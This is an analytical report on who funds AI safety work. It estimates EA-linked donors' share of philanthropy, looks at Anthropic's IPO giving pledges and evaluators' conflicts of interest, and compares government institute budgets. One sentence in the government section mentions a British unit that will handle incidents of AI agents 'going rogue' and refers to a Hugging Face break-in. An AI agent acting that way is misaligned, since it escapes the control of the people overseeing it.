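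Coefficient Giving counts as an EA funder, for the reasons given earlier, and the Long-Term Future Fund is plainly one. Four other funders are harder to classify. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools money from several donors, and Manifund lets individual grantmakers make independent choices on a public website. None of the four is obviously an EA organization today, but all work in a field where past ties to EA are common, so only the broad count includes them. Tallinn's fund is also only in the broad count, and Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, is in neither.

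| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | Yes | Yes |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | No | Yes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | No | Yes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $29M | No | Yes |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | No | No |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $10M | No | Yes |
| Manifund | $6M | No | Yes |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3M | Yes | Yes |
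| **Total** | **$499M** | **$354M (71%)** | **$489M (98%)** |

The amounts for the Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund are rough annual rates, but they are too small to affect the share much. Using the bulletin's original figures for Coefficient Giving and Tallinn's fund would raise the narrow share from 71 to 73 percent.

The narrow share depends mostly on whether Coefficient Giving is classified as an EA funder. If it is not, the share falls from 71 percent to less than 1 percent, because only the Long-Term Future Fund is left. By comparison, counting Longview as EA-linked would raise the share to 83 percent, and counting either Macroscopic or Tallinn's fund would raise it to 77 percent. The broad count would hardly change if Coefficient Giving were reclassified, since it would still qualify through its past.

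The share also depends on whether grants are classified by adviser or by donor. Outside donors supplied a fifth of the money Coefficient Giving gave overall. If they supplied the same fraction of its AI grants and have no ties to EA, the narrow share drops to 57 percent. That figure is probably too low, because the only outside donations Coefficient Giving quantified for Transformer were for global health.

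Coefficient Giving's share looks much smaller when measured by number of grants instead of dollars. In 2025, Manifund made 234 grants and Coefficient Giving made 226, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Coefficient Giving made 39 percent of the grants from the four funders with published grant counts.

The table still counts some money more than once. The bulletin's compiler gives the example of Tactical Opportunities money distributed through Manifund, but thinks such repeats would not change the overall picture. That seems right, because even if every dollar from the three smallest regranting funds also appears in another row, removing them all raises the narrow share only to 73 percent.

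Donors missing from the table could be a larger source of error, and they include at least the Future of Life Institute and the Navigation Fund. The narrow share would fall below half only if missing donors outside EA had given another $209 million in 2025, which is more than all the listed funders except Coefficient Giving gave together. That is possible, but someone would probably have noticed most of that money.

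### A much lower figure for 2024

One estimate suggests a much larger pool of money. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, published in October 2025 under the organization's old name, estimated that philanthropy for climate change, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. Dividing by 20 gives $450–750 million for AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving's $168 million would then be only 22 to 37 percent of the total.

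That is hard to reconcile with the lists of known funders. Longview gave the field at most about $30 million in 2024. Even a total of $450 million would require about $250 million from donors other than Longview and Coefficient Giving, and neither McAleese nor the bulletin lists a donor who gave that much. The estimate may have used a wider definition of AI safety than the $168 million figure did and included policy grants, some of them Coefficient Giving's own. The ratio may also be rough. Without the figures behind the ratio, the named funders are the better basis for a share, but the discrepancy is a good reason not to treat 71 percent as precise.

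The same document makes a share of 22 percent look unlikely, because it describes Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding". A funder with an interest in seeming less dominant probably would not say this if about 80 percent of the funding came from elsewhere.

### Why Coefficient Giving wants other donors

The statement comes from an appeal to new donors, so Coefficient Giving had a reason to stress the need for them. It offered to help anyone giving at least $250,000 a year, and its staff were already advising more than 20 individual donors to AI safety. But some of the reasons it gave were unflattering to itself, which makes them more believable. It said it and Good Ventures had blind spots that others could correct. It also admitted it had been slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more worthwhile,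 and was glad the Tactical Opportunities Fund had paid for some of that work in the meantime.

Good Ventures also turns down some grants that its advisers would like to make, such as grants to conservative groups working on AI policy. Relying on a dominant donor is a particular problem for policy groups, because politicians judge them partly by who funds them. A right-of-center think tank benefits from right-of-center donors, and a group working in Brussels benefits from European ones. For such reasons, Coefficient Giving said it could usually find opportunities for outside donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as the least cost-effective AI safety grants that Good Ventures would fund. That estimate comes from the organization seeking the donations, and outsiders cannot easily check it.

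Many of Good Ventures' top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source. When such a group finds another donor, Good Ventures can give more without exceeding that limit, so each outside dollar brings in about one more from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving has sometimes offered formal matches on the same terms.

Matching makes individual grantees less dependent on one donor, but it does less to reduce the dependence of the field as a whole. If donors outside EA had given another $50 million in 2025, EA's narrow share would have fallen from 71 to 64 percent. If Good Ventures had matched every one of those dollars, the share would have fallen only to 67 percent. As long as every outside dollar brings one from Good Ventures, the share can approach 50 percent but never go below it. The policy makes sense for a funder that wants more safety research, but it won't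 by itself make the field financially independent.

### The forecasts for 2026

In mid-2026 the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast that nine funders would give about $1.8 billion over the year. Coefficient Giving would almost triple its giving to $1 billion, but its share of the total would fall from 70 percent in 2025 to 56 percent. The other funders together would give more than five times as much as in 2025. Most of their increase would come from Longview, which would go from $60 million to $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, which would go from nothing to $250 million.

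The broad count shows no such decline. Read strictly, it includes the OpenAI Foundation because of the 2017 grant to OpenAI, which brings the share to 99 percent. Without the foundation, the share is 85 percent. The lower figure is the more useful upper bound, since few people would call the foundation an EA donor because of that grant.

The fall in the narrow share depends on forecasts, some more reliable than others. Coefficient Giving confirmed after August that it was on course to pass $1 billion. Longview's $350 million is double the amount it moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a guess based on the $130 million it had granted by midyear and its plan to give $1 billion to all its causes. If the foundation stopped at $130 million, Coefficient Giving's share would be 60 percent. If Longview also moved nothing more after June, Coefficient Giving's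 share would be 67 percent, close to the previous year's level.

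## Technology fortunes, AI company shares and science foundations

When other donors' giving grows faster than Coefficient Giving's, Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety philanthropy falls, but EA's share falls only if those donors are outside EA. Most of the newer donors made their money in software, cryptocurrency or AI. The largest potential donors are the founders and staff of Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November 2026. Some of them reject the EA label but have signed EA's best-known pledge or married into its leadership, so rejecting the label doesn't establish that they are outside EA.

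### Signs that a donor belongs to EA's networks

Donors' descriptions of themselves are easy to look up but are weak evidence. The collapse of FTX gave wealthy people a reason to avoid the EA name, and the Trump administration's attacks gave them another. A donor's denial of being an effective altruist shows fairly well how they identify, but it is a poor predictor of where their money will go.

A giving pledge is somewhat better evidence. About 12,000 people in 120 countries have signed the Giving What We Can pledge, according to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026). They choose the charities themselves, so Giving What We Can doesn't control the money. A signature also remains even if the person signed as a student and has had no contact with the movement since.

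The choice of adviser matters more, because very rich people rarely read grant applications. An adviser's shortlist largely determines which groups a new donor hears about. Transformer reports that the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project, like Longview Philanthropy, advise large AI safety donors and offer funds they can join. Cameron Meyer Shorb runs Wild Animal Initiative, a research nonprofit that hopes for gifts from Anthropic staff. He told the Associated Press (via WFTV) that he had met a couple of the company's employees but that his relationships with philanthropic advisers might matter more.

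A donor's choice of grantees can also be evidence of EA influence. Someone who funds bednets, shrimp welfare and AI safety is probably following EA's priorities, because few people would choose all three for other reasons. Supporting the same AI safety groups as EA donors is much weaker evidence, because the field has so few established nonprofits that donors with nothing else in common end up funding the same ones.

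The result of the removal test depends on who controls the money, and a foundation's board may want different things from the person who made the fortune. The people who control the money and their advisers matter most for predicting future grants.

### Skype and cryptocurrency fortunes

Jaan Tallinn came to AI risk through the rationalist community, by reading Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays. At his Survival and Flourishing Fund, a panel of recommenders studies the applications, and each member estimates how much good each additional dollar would do at each group. Software combines the estimates into a proposed list of grants, and Tallinn decides which to fund. The recommenders have a lot of influence over the grants, but he could replace them all.

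Tallinn's money is therefore independent of Coefficient Giving, and his funding for AI work, about $29 million a year, would continue if Moskovitz and Tuna left the field. He is in the broad count only because of his long history with EA groups. He also led Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021, so some of his future giving may depend on the company's share price.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, donated the $665 million in cryptocurrency that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. That is about 23 times what Tallinn's fund gave to AI work in 2025. Buterin gave it outright, so the institute's leaders control the proceeds, and neither he nor any EA funder can withdraw the money. The gift is close to the irrevocable endowment that the commenter on the Good Ventures announcement accepted as a real source of independence.

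The institute still has ties to effective altruism from its early years. Tallinn helped found it, and Open Philanthropy gave it about $1.2 million in 2015 for a round of AI safety research grants. Under the broad count, that grant alone makes the institute EA-linked, although Buterin's gift was more than 500 times as large.

Jed McCaleb, who helped create the cryptocurrency networks Ripple and Stellar, finances the Navigation Fund. After Good Ventures stopped funding shrimp and insect welfare, the fund took over several grants in those areas that few donors outside EA would have wanted. The fund falls outside both counts unless McCaleb or his senior staff have a background in EA, because sharing grantees with EA isn't enough for either.

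That exposes a gap in the broad count, which is based on where donors come from, not what they support. A fund could copy all of Coefficient Giving's grants and still count as independent. Its money would be independent, since its grants would continue if Coefficient Giving closed, but it would be badly wrong to call its ideas independent.

### Schmidt Sciences, the OpenAI Foundation and older foundations

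Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy have mostly funded the use of AI in science. ABC News' *Foundations seek to advance AI for good* described them as AI enthusiasts in 2023. By then they had committed hundreds of millions of dollars to AI programs at Schmidt Futures, an earlier venture, including a $148 million program to help postdoctoral researchers apply AI to science and engineering. Schmidt Sciences gave far less to AI safety, roughly $10 million in 2025. It shares grantees such as FAR.AI with Coefficient Giving, probably because there are so few to choose from, and is not included in either count.

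The OpenAI Foundation has almost no current tie to EA. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* noted at the time that some of the directors who removed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023 had EA connections, but Altman soon returned and those directors left. The foundation's board overlaps heavily with OpenAI's. If the foundation gives $250 million to AI safety in 2026, the field will depend less on EA and more on OpenAI, whose products it studies.

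Older foundations have neither problem, but they have different goals. In October 2025 ten of them, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar, launched Humanity AI, a joint $500 million program over five years (Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025)). At $100 million a year, it equals a fifth of the AI safety giving counted for 2025. Its priorities are democracy, education, the humanities, labor and security, so most of its grants will probably fall outside a field defined by severe or catastrophic harm. But if even a fifth of the money went to reducing such harm, that would be twice what Schmidt Sciences gave.

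Some of these foundations own shares in Anthropic. Leaders of Ford and Omidyar wrote in Observer's *The Case for Investing in Responsible A.I* (2024) that they had recently bought shares together with the Nathan Cummings Foundation. Eric Schmidt invested in the 2021 round that Tallinn led. Owning Anthropic stock therefore doesn't show that an investor belongs to EA, although it does give the investor a financial interest in the company's performance.

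### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, and reached a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity. The Associated Press valued that promise at $112 billion, based on the IPO price. Earlier in the year, when private investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer had valued the promise at $37.8 billion.

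World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, which relays a Fortune report, puts the value of the founders' promise at about $150 billion. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives share counts from the prospectus, which show that each founder holds between 241 and 245 million shares, or 1.70 billion in all. The promised 80 percent is 1.36 billion shares, worth $112 billion at about $82 a share and $150 billion at about $110. The higher figure probably reflects the market price when trading began. By November 24 the shares had fallen below the IPO price, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, so even $112 billion had become too high.

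Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the pledges are voluntary and that the founders can revoke them, and it named no recipients or dates. The founders may give through charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds, which are accounts that let a donor take the tax deduction now and choose the charities later. US law sets no deadline for paying money out of such an account, so a founder could fulfil the pledge before any operating charity received money.

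The founders also have tax reasons to give shares instead of cash. They can deduct the shares' full market value from their income and never pay tax on the gain, according to UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire*. Some members of Congress object to the lost revenue. If Congress changed the rules, giving would become more expensive for people who have no legal duty to give.

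Staff may become important donors too. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The company matches employees' share donations with more of its own stock. About half of the workforce takes part in the matching program, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Some employees have invited charities to the San Francisco offices to help plan their giving, and Takvim reports that animal welfare is among the causes they favor.

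Anthropic says the founders' pledges, the matching program and a new corporate fund together cover roughly 20 percent of its shares. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that is about $300 billion. TechCrunch, as cited by Dagens PS, estimates the various commitments by Anthropic and its employees at about $156 billion. These estimates are too far apart for either to be treated as a budget.

### Who will control the Public Benefit Fund

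Anthropic announced its corporate fund, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a month before the listing. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company committed 5 percent of its shares to the Fund, subject to stockholder approval. Those shares would be worth $75 billion at the debut valuation. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline when it announced the Fund, but if it were $1.5 trillion, the first addition would become possible at $2.25 trillion.

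Anthropic set up the Fund as a wholly owned limited liability company. An independent foundation would have had its own board and a legal duty to serve charitable purposes. Anthropic wanted the freedom to combine different forms of giving, including direct payments to groups of people. It ruled out using the Fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, Anthropic promised to give details of the Fund's governance in the following months. Anthropic's board will control the Fund unless the governance terms give that power to someone else.

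The Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the founders, elects most of that board, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Shareholders elect the rest, and the founders control that vote because a special share gives them 50.1 percent of it. Donating shares wouldn't weaken the founders' control, because each can give away up to 98 percent of the shares held at the listing and still help decide how to vote the special share.

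Neil "Buddy" Shah chairs the trust (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*). He works in global health and was once a managing director of GiveWell, so the broad count includes him. In December 2023 TheWrap counted at least two trustees with EA connections: Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Zachary Robinson, who now heads the Centre for Effective Altruism. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, is the newest trustee and joined in October 2026. The directors include Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House. A few people with an EA past thus have some indirect influence over the Fund, but EA donors and organizations have no formal power over it.

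The Fund may not matter much to AI safety. As an example of what the Fund might do, Anthropic cited helping workers who lose their jobs to AI. The company said it keeps research on AI safety and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) in-house because that research also has commercial value. Independent safety groups could still apply, but nothing announced so far suggests that they are a priority.

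### Pledges, conferences and denials

Dario and Daniela Amodei have both distanced themselves from EA, but Dario had close ties to it in its early days. He was the 43rd person to join Giving What We Can, in 2010, when he was a graduate student. Two other founders, Tom Brown and Jack Clark, have also signed the group's pledge. Jared Kaplan, another founder, has recalled that when he and Dario were doctoral students, they spent a car journey discussing how to investigate which charitable causes "could do the most good". Transformer also calls Ben Mann a co-founder, although he is not among the seven in the prospectus. In 2019, Mann published a post titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist."

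Holden Karnofsky, Daniela's husband, is the most important current tie. He is a founder of EA's largest funder and led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's main safety policy. That role gives him direct influence over how the company manages risk, but not control of its founders' donations.

Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. This is good evidence that Anthropic is closer to EA than its rivals are. But they made up only about 0.6 percent of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, and the recruiters may have gone just to hire.

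The Wall Street Journal also counted pledges and found at least 50 people with links to the company who had signed, as Madata.gr reports, while the Financial Times found more than 60. These counts can't be used to calculate the share of current staff who have signed, because the Financial Times included former employees and the Journal also included investors. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, has signed, for example. Sixty people would be 1.1 percent of the company's 5,300 staff, but if 20 of them had left, the share would be 0.8 percent. A count that includes former staff has to be divided by the number of people who have ever worked at the company, which is not public.

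The counts may also be too low, because reporters can count only the signers they can identify. Transformer guessed that dozens of employees, and possibly hundreds, had signed. If so, the share could be several times higher than in the newspaper counts.

The share of Anthropic's employees who have pledged is a poor guide to how much money is pledged. Amodei, Brown and Clark are only three of thousands of employees, but they hold 43 percent of the founders' shares. The Economist estimated that their 10 percent pledges alone come to about $6 billion. That fits the IPO price, at which each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion. If half the workforce joins the matching program, about 2,650 people will take part, more than 40 times the number of known pledgers. Most of Anthropic's future donors have therefore probably never signed EA's best-known pledge.

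The ties can be real and the denials true, because people can leave a movement, or never quite join it, and still keep a promise they made under its influence. The narrow count excludes the founders, but the broad count includes at least the three who signed. Their grants and choice of advisers will be much better evidence than their biographies. In an early sign pointing away from EA, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings program for American children.

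### How much could reach AI safety

Suppose the founders keep their promise in full, the shares hold their IPO price, and 1 percent of the money goes to AI safety in equal amounts over ten years. One percent of $112 billion is $1.12 billion, or $112 million a year. In 2025, that would have made the founders the second-largest funder of AI safety, giving about a third as much as Coefficient Giving. It would add only 6 percent to the $1.8 billion forecast for 2026.

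No founder has announced a percentage for AI safety, so the 1 percent is only an illustration. The table adds three possible amounts to the 2026 forecast, in which Coefficient Giving supplies $1 billion. The table counts Coefficient Giving as the only other EA-linked funder.

| Portion spent on AI safety | Amount per year | EA share if the founders are outside EA | EA share if they are inside |
|---|---|---|---|
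| None | $0 | 56% | 56% |
| 1% | $112M | 52% | 58% |
| 5% | $560M | 42% | 66% |
| 10% | $1.12B | 34% | 73% |

At 1 percent, it hardly matters whether Anthropic's founders are classified as EA donors. At 10 percent, they would give more than Coefficient Giving, and their classification could determine whether the field looks mostly independent of EA or mostly dependent on it. Reports of EA's share of funding after 2027 should therefore list Anthropic money separately until the founders' choices are clearer.

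There are reasons to expect more than 1 percent. Many of the company's early employees joined because they feared what AI could do, and Takvim reports that they hope to spend their wealth on reducing existential risk. But when Dario Amodei announced the founders' pledge in January 2026, he also argued that people enriched by AI have a duty to deal with its economic consequences, which could mean helping displaced workers. Charities working on global poverty and animal welfare are also courting these donors.

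The 1 percent scenario would yield only $56 million a year if the share price halved or half the founders changed their minds. Spending the money well will also take time. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" and not automatic.

Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, calculated that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. One percent of that would be $370 million, slightly more than Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new money to change his organization's position. He said in July that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot but that he did not expect it to be "overwhelmingly dominant".

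Moskovitz, who with Tuna is EA's largest donor, was also an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson told the New York Times that the two moved their stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. If the stake eventually funds AI safety grants, Anthropic shares will be a source of both these donors' grants and the new money that was supposed to reduce their share of AI safety funding.

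### Evaluators and donors from the company they review

Anthropic's safety policy, as revised in February 2026, requires outside reviewers of the company's safety claims to have no financial interest in it. Likely candidates include nonprofits such as METR. But soon afterward Karnofsky wrote on LessWrong that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become a major source of donations for the groups that might review the company.

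A reviewing organization could own no Anthropic shares and still get $4 million of its $10 million budget from people who do. Its managers would know that a damning report might lower the share price and annoy those donors. Even if nobody threatened them, expecting a harder fundraising year after a harsh report would be enough to put pressure on them.

Donors can also shape the field by choosing whom to support. Transformer expects little Anthropic money to reach groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. If donors favor research that companies can adopt without slowing down, the groups that do it will grow faster, even if every grantee remains honest. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, already accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her because it serves Anthropic's interests.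 A refusal alone doesn't prove that motive, since a funder may think protests don't work.

Karnofsky defends the approach on practical grounds, favoring measures that help companies reduce more risks without slowing the companies down, presumably because companies are more likely to adopt them. Critics call this motivated reasoning by people whose wealth depends on the company's growth. At least one employee with equity has responded publicly that the equity doesn't affect his decisions much and that the good the money can do is worth the risk. He may be right about himself, but outsiders can't verify it.

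The size of the workforce is a better argument. Thousands of employees won't all agree, and some may give to groups that criticize their employer. A field with many medium-sized donors could be freer than one that relies on a single couple. But the employees share an employer and a financial interest, and may well share advisers, which weakens the argument.

Anthropic has also begun to pay for outside evaluation directly. In September 2026 it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, which will place evaluators inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or at least $200 million a year. Anthropic's part alone is nearly twice the yearly amount in the 1 percent scenario. Evaluators paid this way don't depend on donations, but they have a conflict of interest because they need to keep their client, as financial auditors always have.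 Accenture also has other business with Anthropic, which is training some of Accenture's engineers.

The 50 percent limit that many of Good Ventures' top grantees set on funding from any single source wouldn't solve this problem, because a hundred Anthropic employees count as a hundred sources even though all their fortunes depend on one share price. An evaluator would need a limit on all money derived from Anthropic, including any from Moskovitz and Tuna's former stake. Advisers such as Longview would also have to tell the evaluator whose money they were passing on.

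## Government and company spending compared with philanthropy

Governments and AI companies have paid for a great deal of AI safety work since 2023, which is not counted in the philanthropic total of about $499 million for 2025. By the narrow count, EA-linked donors supplied 71 percent of that total. Adding government spending lowers their share to between 50 and 60 percent. Adding what AI companies spend on their own safety teams could lower it to about 20 percent, but only the companies know that amount, and outside guesses can differ by a factor of ten.

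### What governments budget

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and funds research on their risks, puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. In its annual report, the British science and technology department (DSIT, 2026) allocated the institute £240 million over the four years from April 2026, or £60 million a year. These figures come to $89 million and $81 million a year at the exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

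The US counterpart is much smaller. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives its budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. That ratio is more consistent with the four-year settlement than with the £66 million figure.

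Congress put at least $55 million into AI research at the center's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for fiscal year 2026. Up to $10 million of this was for the center, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*. Neither amount is the same as US spending on AI safety. *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), puts the center's current budget slightly higher, at $11 million, and lists a request for $28 million for fiscal year 2027. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs as a whole by $115 million.

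| Government figure | Amount | Period | Dollars per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, its own figure | £66M | One financial year | $89M |
| UK institute, DSIT settlement | £240M | Four years from April 2026 | $81M |
| UK institute, extra money in the October 2026 Budget | £120M | Not stated | $40M if spread over four years, $161M if spent in one |
| US center, current budget | $10–11M | Fiscal year 2026 | $10–11M |
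| US center, administration's request | $28M | Fiscal year 2027 | $28M, if Congress agrees |
| US center, House bill | $100M a year | 2027 to 2029 | Nothing until Congress appropriates it |

The $100 million a year in the last row is proposed funding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would put the center into law. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) gives the proposed funding and reports that Republicans hope to pass the bill before Democrats take control of the House in January. The bill would only authorize the spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year in a separate appropriations bill.

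Other governments' spending is harder to isolate. Canada promised C$50 million over five years, or roughly US$7 million a year, when it announced its institute in 2024. The European Union's AI Office enforces the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, and much of its budget therefore pays for AI regulation in general. Japan, South Korea and Singapore each placed their institutes inside a larger public or university body. The calculations below use an assumption that these five spend an average of $10 million a year each on severe risks, or $50 million in total, but their real spending could be well above or below that.

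### Credits, computers and other duties

HM Treasury's October 2026 announcement, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, lists four items under AI security: £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for the AI Security Institute, £70 million for a center that finds software vulnerabilities and £60 million for a national cyber defense program. They total £415 million ($557 million), more than all the AI safety philanthropy counted for 2025. Only 29 percent of that is for the institute. Most of the rest pays for using AI to defend against hackers and pathogens, which is valuable but differs from making AI itself safe.

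A £40 million item in the full Budget is easier to count as AI safety spending. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists it as funding for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. Few people would exclude that work from AI safety after the Hugging Face break-in.

The biosecurity money includes £100 million for a new laboratory, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The companies value these credits at their own prices but bear only the cost of the computing the laboratory uses, and the laboratory can't pay salaries with them. Adding the full £200 million would therefore triple the laboratory's apparent budget but overstate its funding. The AI Security Institute similarly has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, over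 20 times its yearly budget, but it shares the machines with many other researchers.

Some of the institutes' duties also lie outside the field. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the responsible minister said the new name reflected risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle (2025), in *Letter AI Security Institute*). The last two are terrible crimes, but not the kind of catastrophe EA donors have in mind. The US center has moved further from the field. In March, NIST (2026) listed its focus areas as spreading AI through the US economy, helping American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries, though its 2027 request does include testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats.

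EA's share of philanthropic and government spending doesn't depend much on how much of the two institutes' spending counts as AI safety. If only half does, their combined total falls from $100 million to $50 million, and EA's share rises by about five percentage points. The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, so anyone who looks for its budget in DSIT's future accounts may wrongly conclude that Britain has stopped funding it.

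### Where the grants go

The British institute spends most of its money on its own work. It employs more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models. It says it can mobilize over £15 million in grants, a little under a quarter of one year's funding. In March 2025 it opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for outside research on risks such as AI misuse and failures in critical systems.

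A larger program, the Alignment Project, pays outside researchers to work on alignment. Greenberg reported in *UK AI Security Institute Launches New £15M Project* that it began in the summer of 2025 with £15 million and partners that included Anthropic, Amazon and Canada's institute. By February 2026 it had more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. Successful applicants can also get computing and advice from the UK institute's scientists.

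The £27 million is hard to classify as government, company or philanthropic money. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* names partners including Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, Australia's institute and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which only the broad count treats as EA-linked. It does not list Coefficient Giving. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, so the government could have supplied at most about £21 million. Some of the charitable money is already in the philanthropic total, so adding the full £27 million to that total and to the institute's budget would count part of it twice.

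Some of the money could reach groups that EA donors already support. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, sits on the project's seven-member advisory board, and Redwood depends heavily on Coefficient Giving. But one adviser's funding is weak evidence about who funds the project's 60 grantees, and the board also includes academics such as Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. The amounts are a better guide, and they are small compared with Coefficient Giving's spending. The average grant is £450,000 (about $600,000), and the total of £27 million (about $36 million) is roughly what Coefficient Giving gave Redwood alone in November 2025. Even if all of it went to EA's usual grantees, it could replace only a tenth of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety that year.

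Safeguarded AI is a separate British program that seeks mathematical guarantees of what an AI system will do. Researchers build a formal model of the system's surroundings, specify which outcomes are acceptable, and then look for a proof that the system will stay within those limits. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, gave the program £59 million. Over four years that would be about £15 million ($20 million) a year, or about a tenth of the £152 million ARIA spent in 2025–26. The program's first director, David Dalrymple, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's center at Oxford, which received large grants from Open Philanthropy. The program's origins are therefore tied to EA through its first director, although the British Treasury pays for it.

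In the United States, a government agency has distributed EA money. Open Philanthropy paid for $5 million of the National Science Foundation's $20 million safety program, so taxpayers supplied only $7.5 million a year over 2023 and 2024. The program funded research on keeping AI systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions and on inspecting their internal logic. Universities and nonprofits such as Redwood could apply.

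Stephen McAleese, in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, thought that EA funders supported most of the academic safety groups he knew of, so a public program open to universities could easily have funded the same people. His estimates of what academia contributes beyond EA's grants are highly uncertain, ranging from $220,000 to $64 million a year. He settled on about $1 million, plus $10 million for the foundation's program in 2023, but half of that $10 million came from Open Philanthropy and should be subtracted. He also cites a rival estimate that academic work on related problems, even after a steep discount for relevance, is worth about as much as everything EA contributes. If that had been true in 2025, academia alone would have reduced EA's share from 71 percent to just over 40 percent.

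### Who has led the institutes

A government-funded institute could still depend on EA for people, but the directors of the British institute have mostly come from government. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, went on to a senior AI post at DSIT. His temporary replacement, Adam Beaumont, had been head of AI at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. In August, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported the appointment of Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur who had advised the government on AI and helped set up the institute.

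The technical leaders had closer ties to EA. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, had helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that both Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn's fund have supported. She also became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025. Geoffrey Irving was the institute's chief scientist before he took charge of Resolution, the alignment organization to which Coefficient Giving committed $160 million in 2026, nearly twice the institute's annual budget. Governments worried about keeping their experts now have to compete with EA's largest funder as well as with AI companies.

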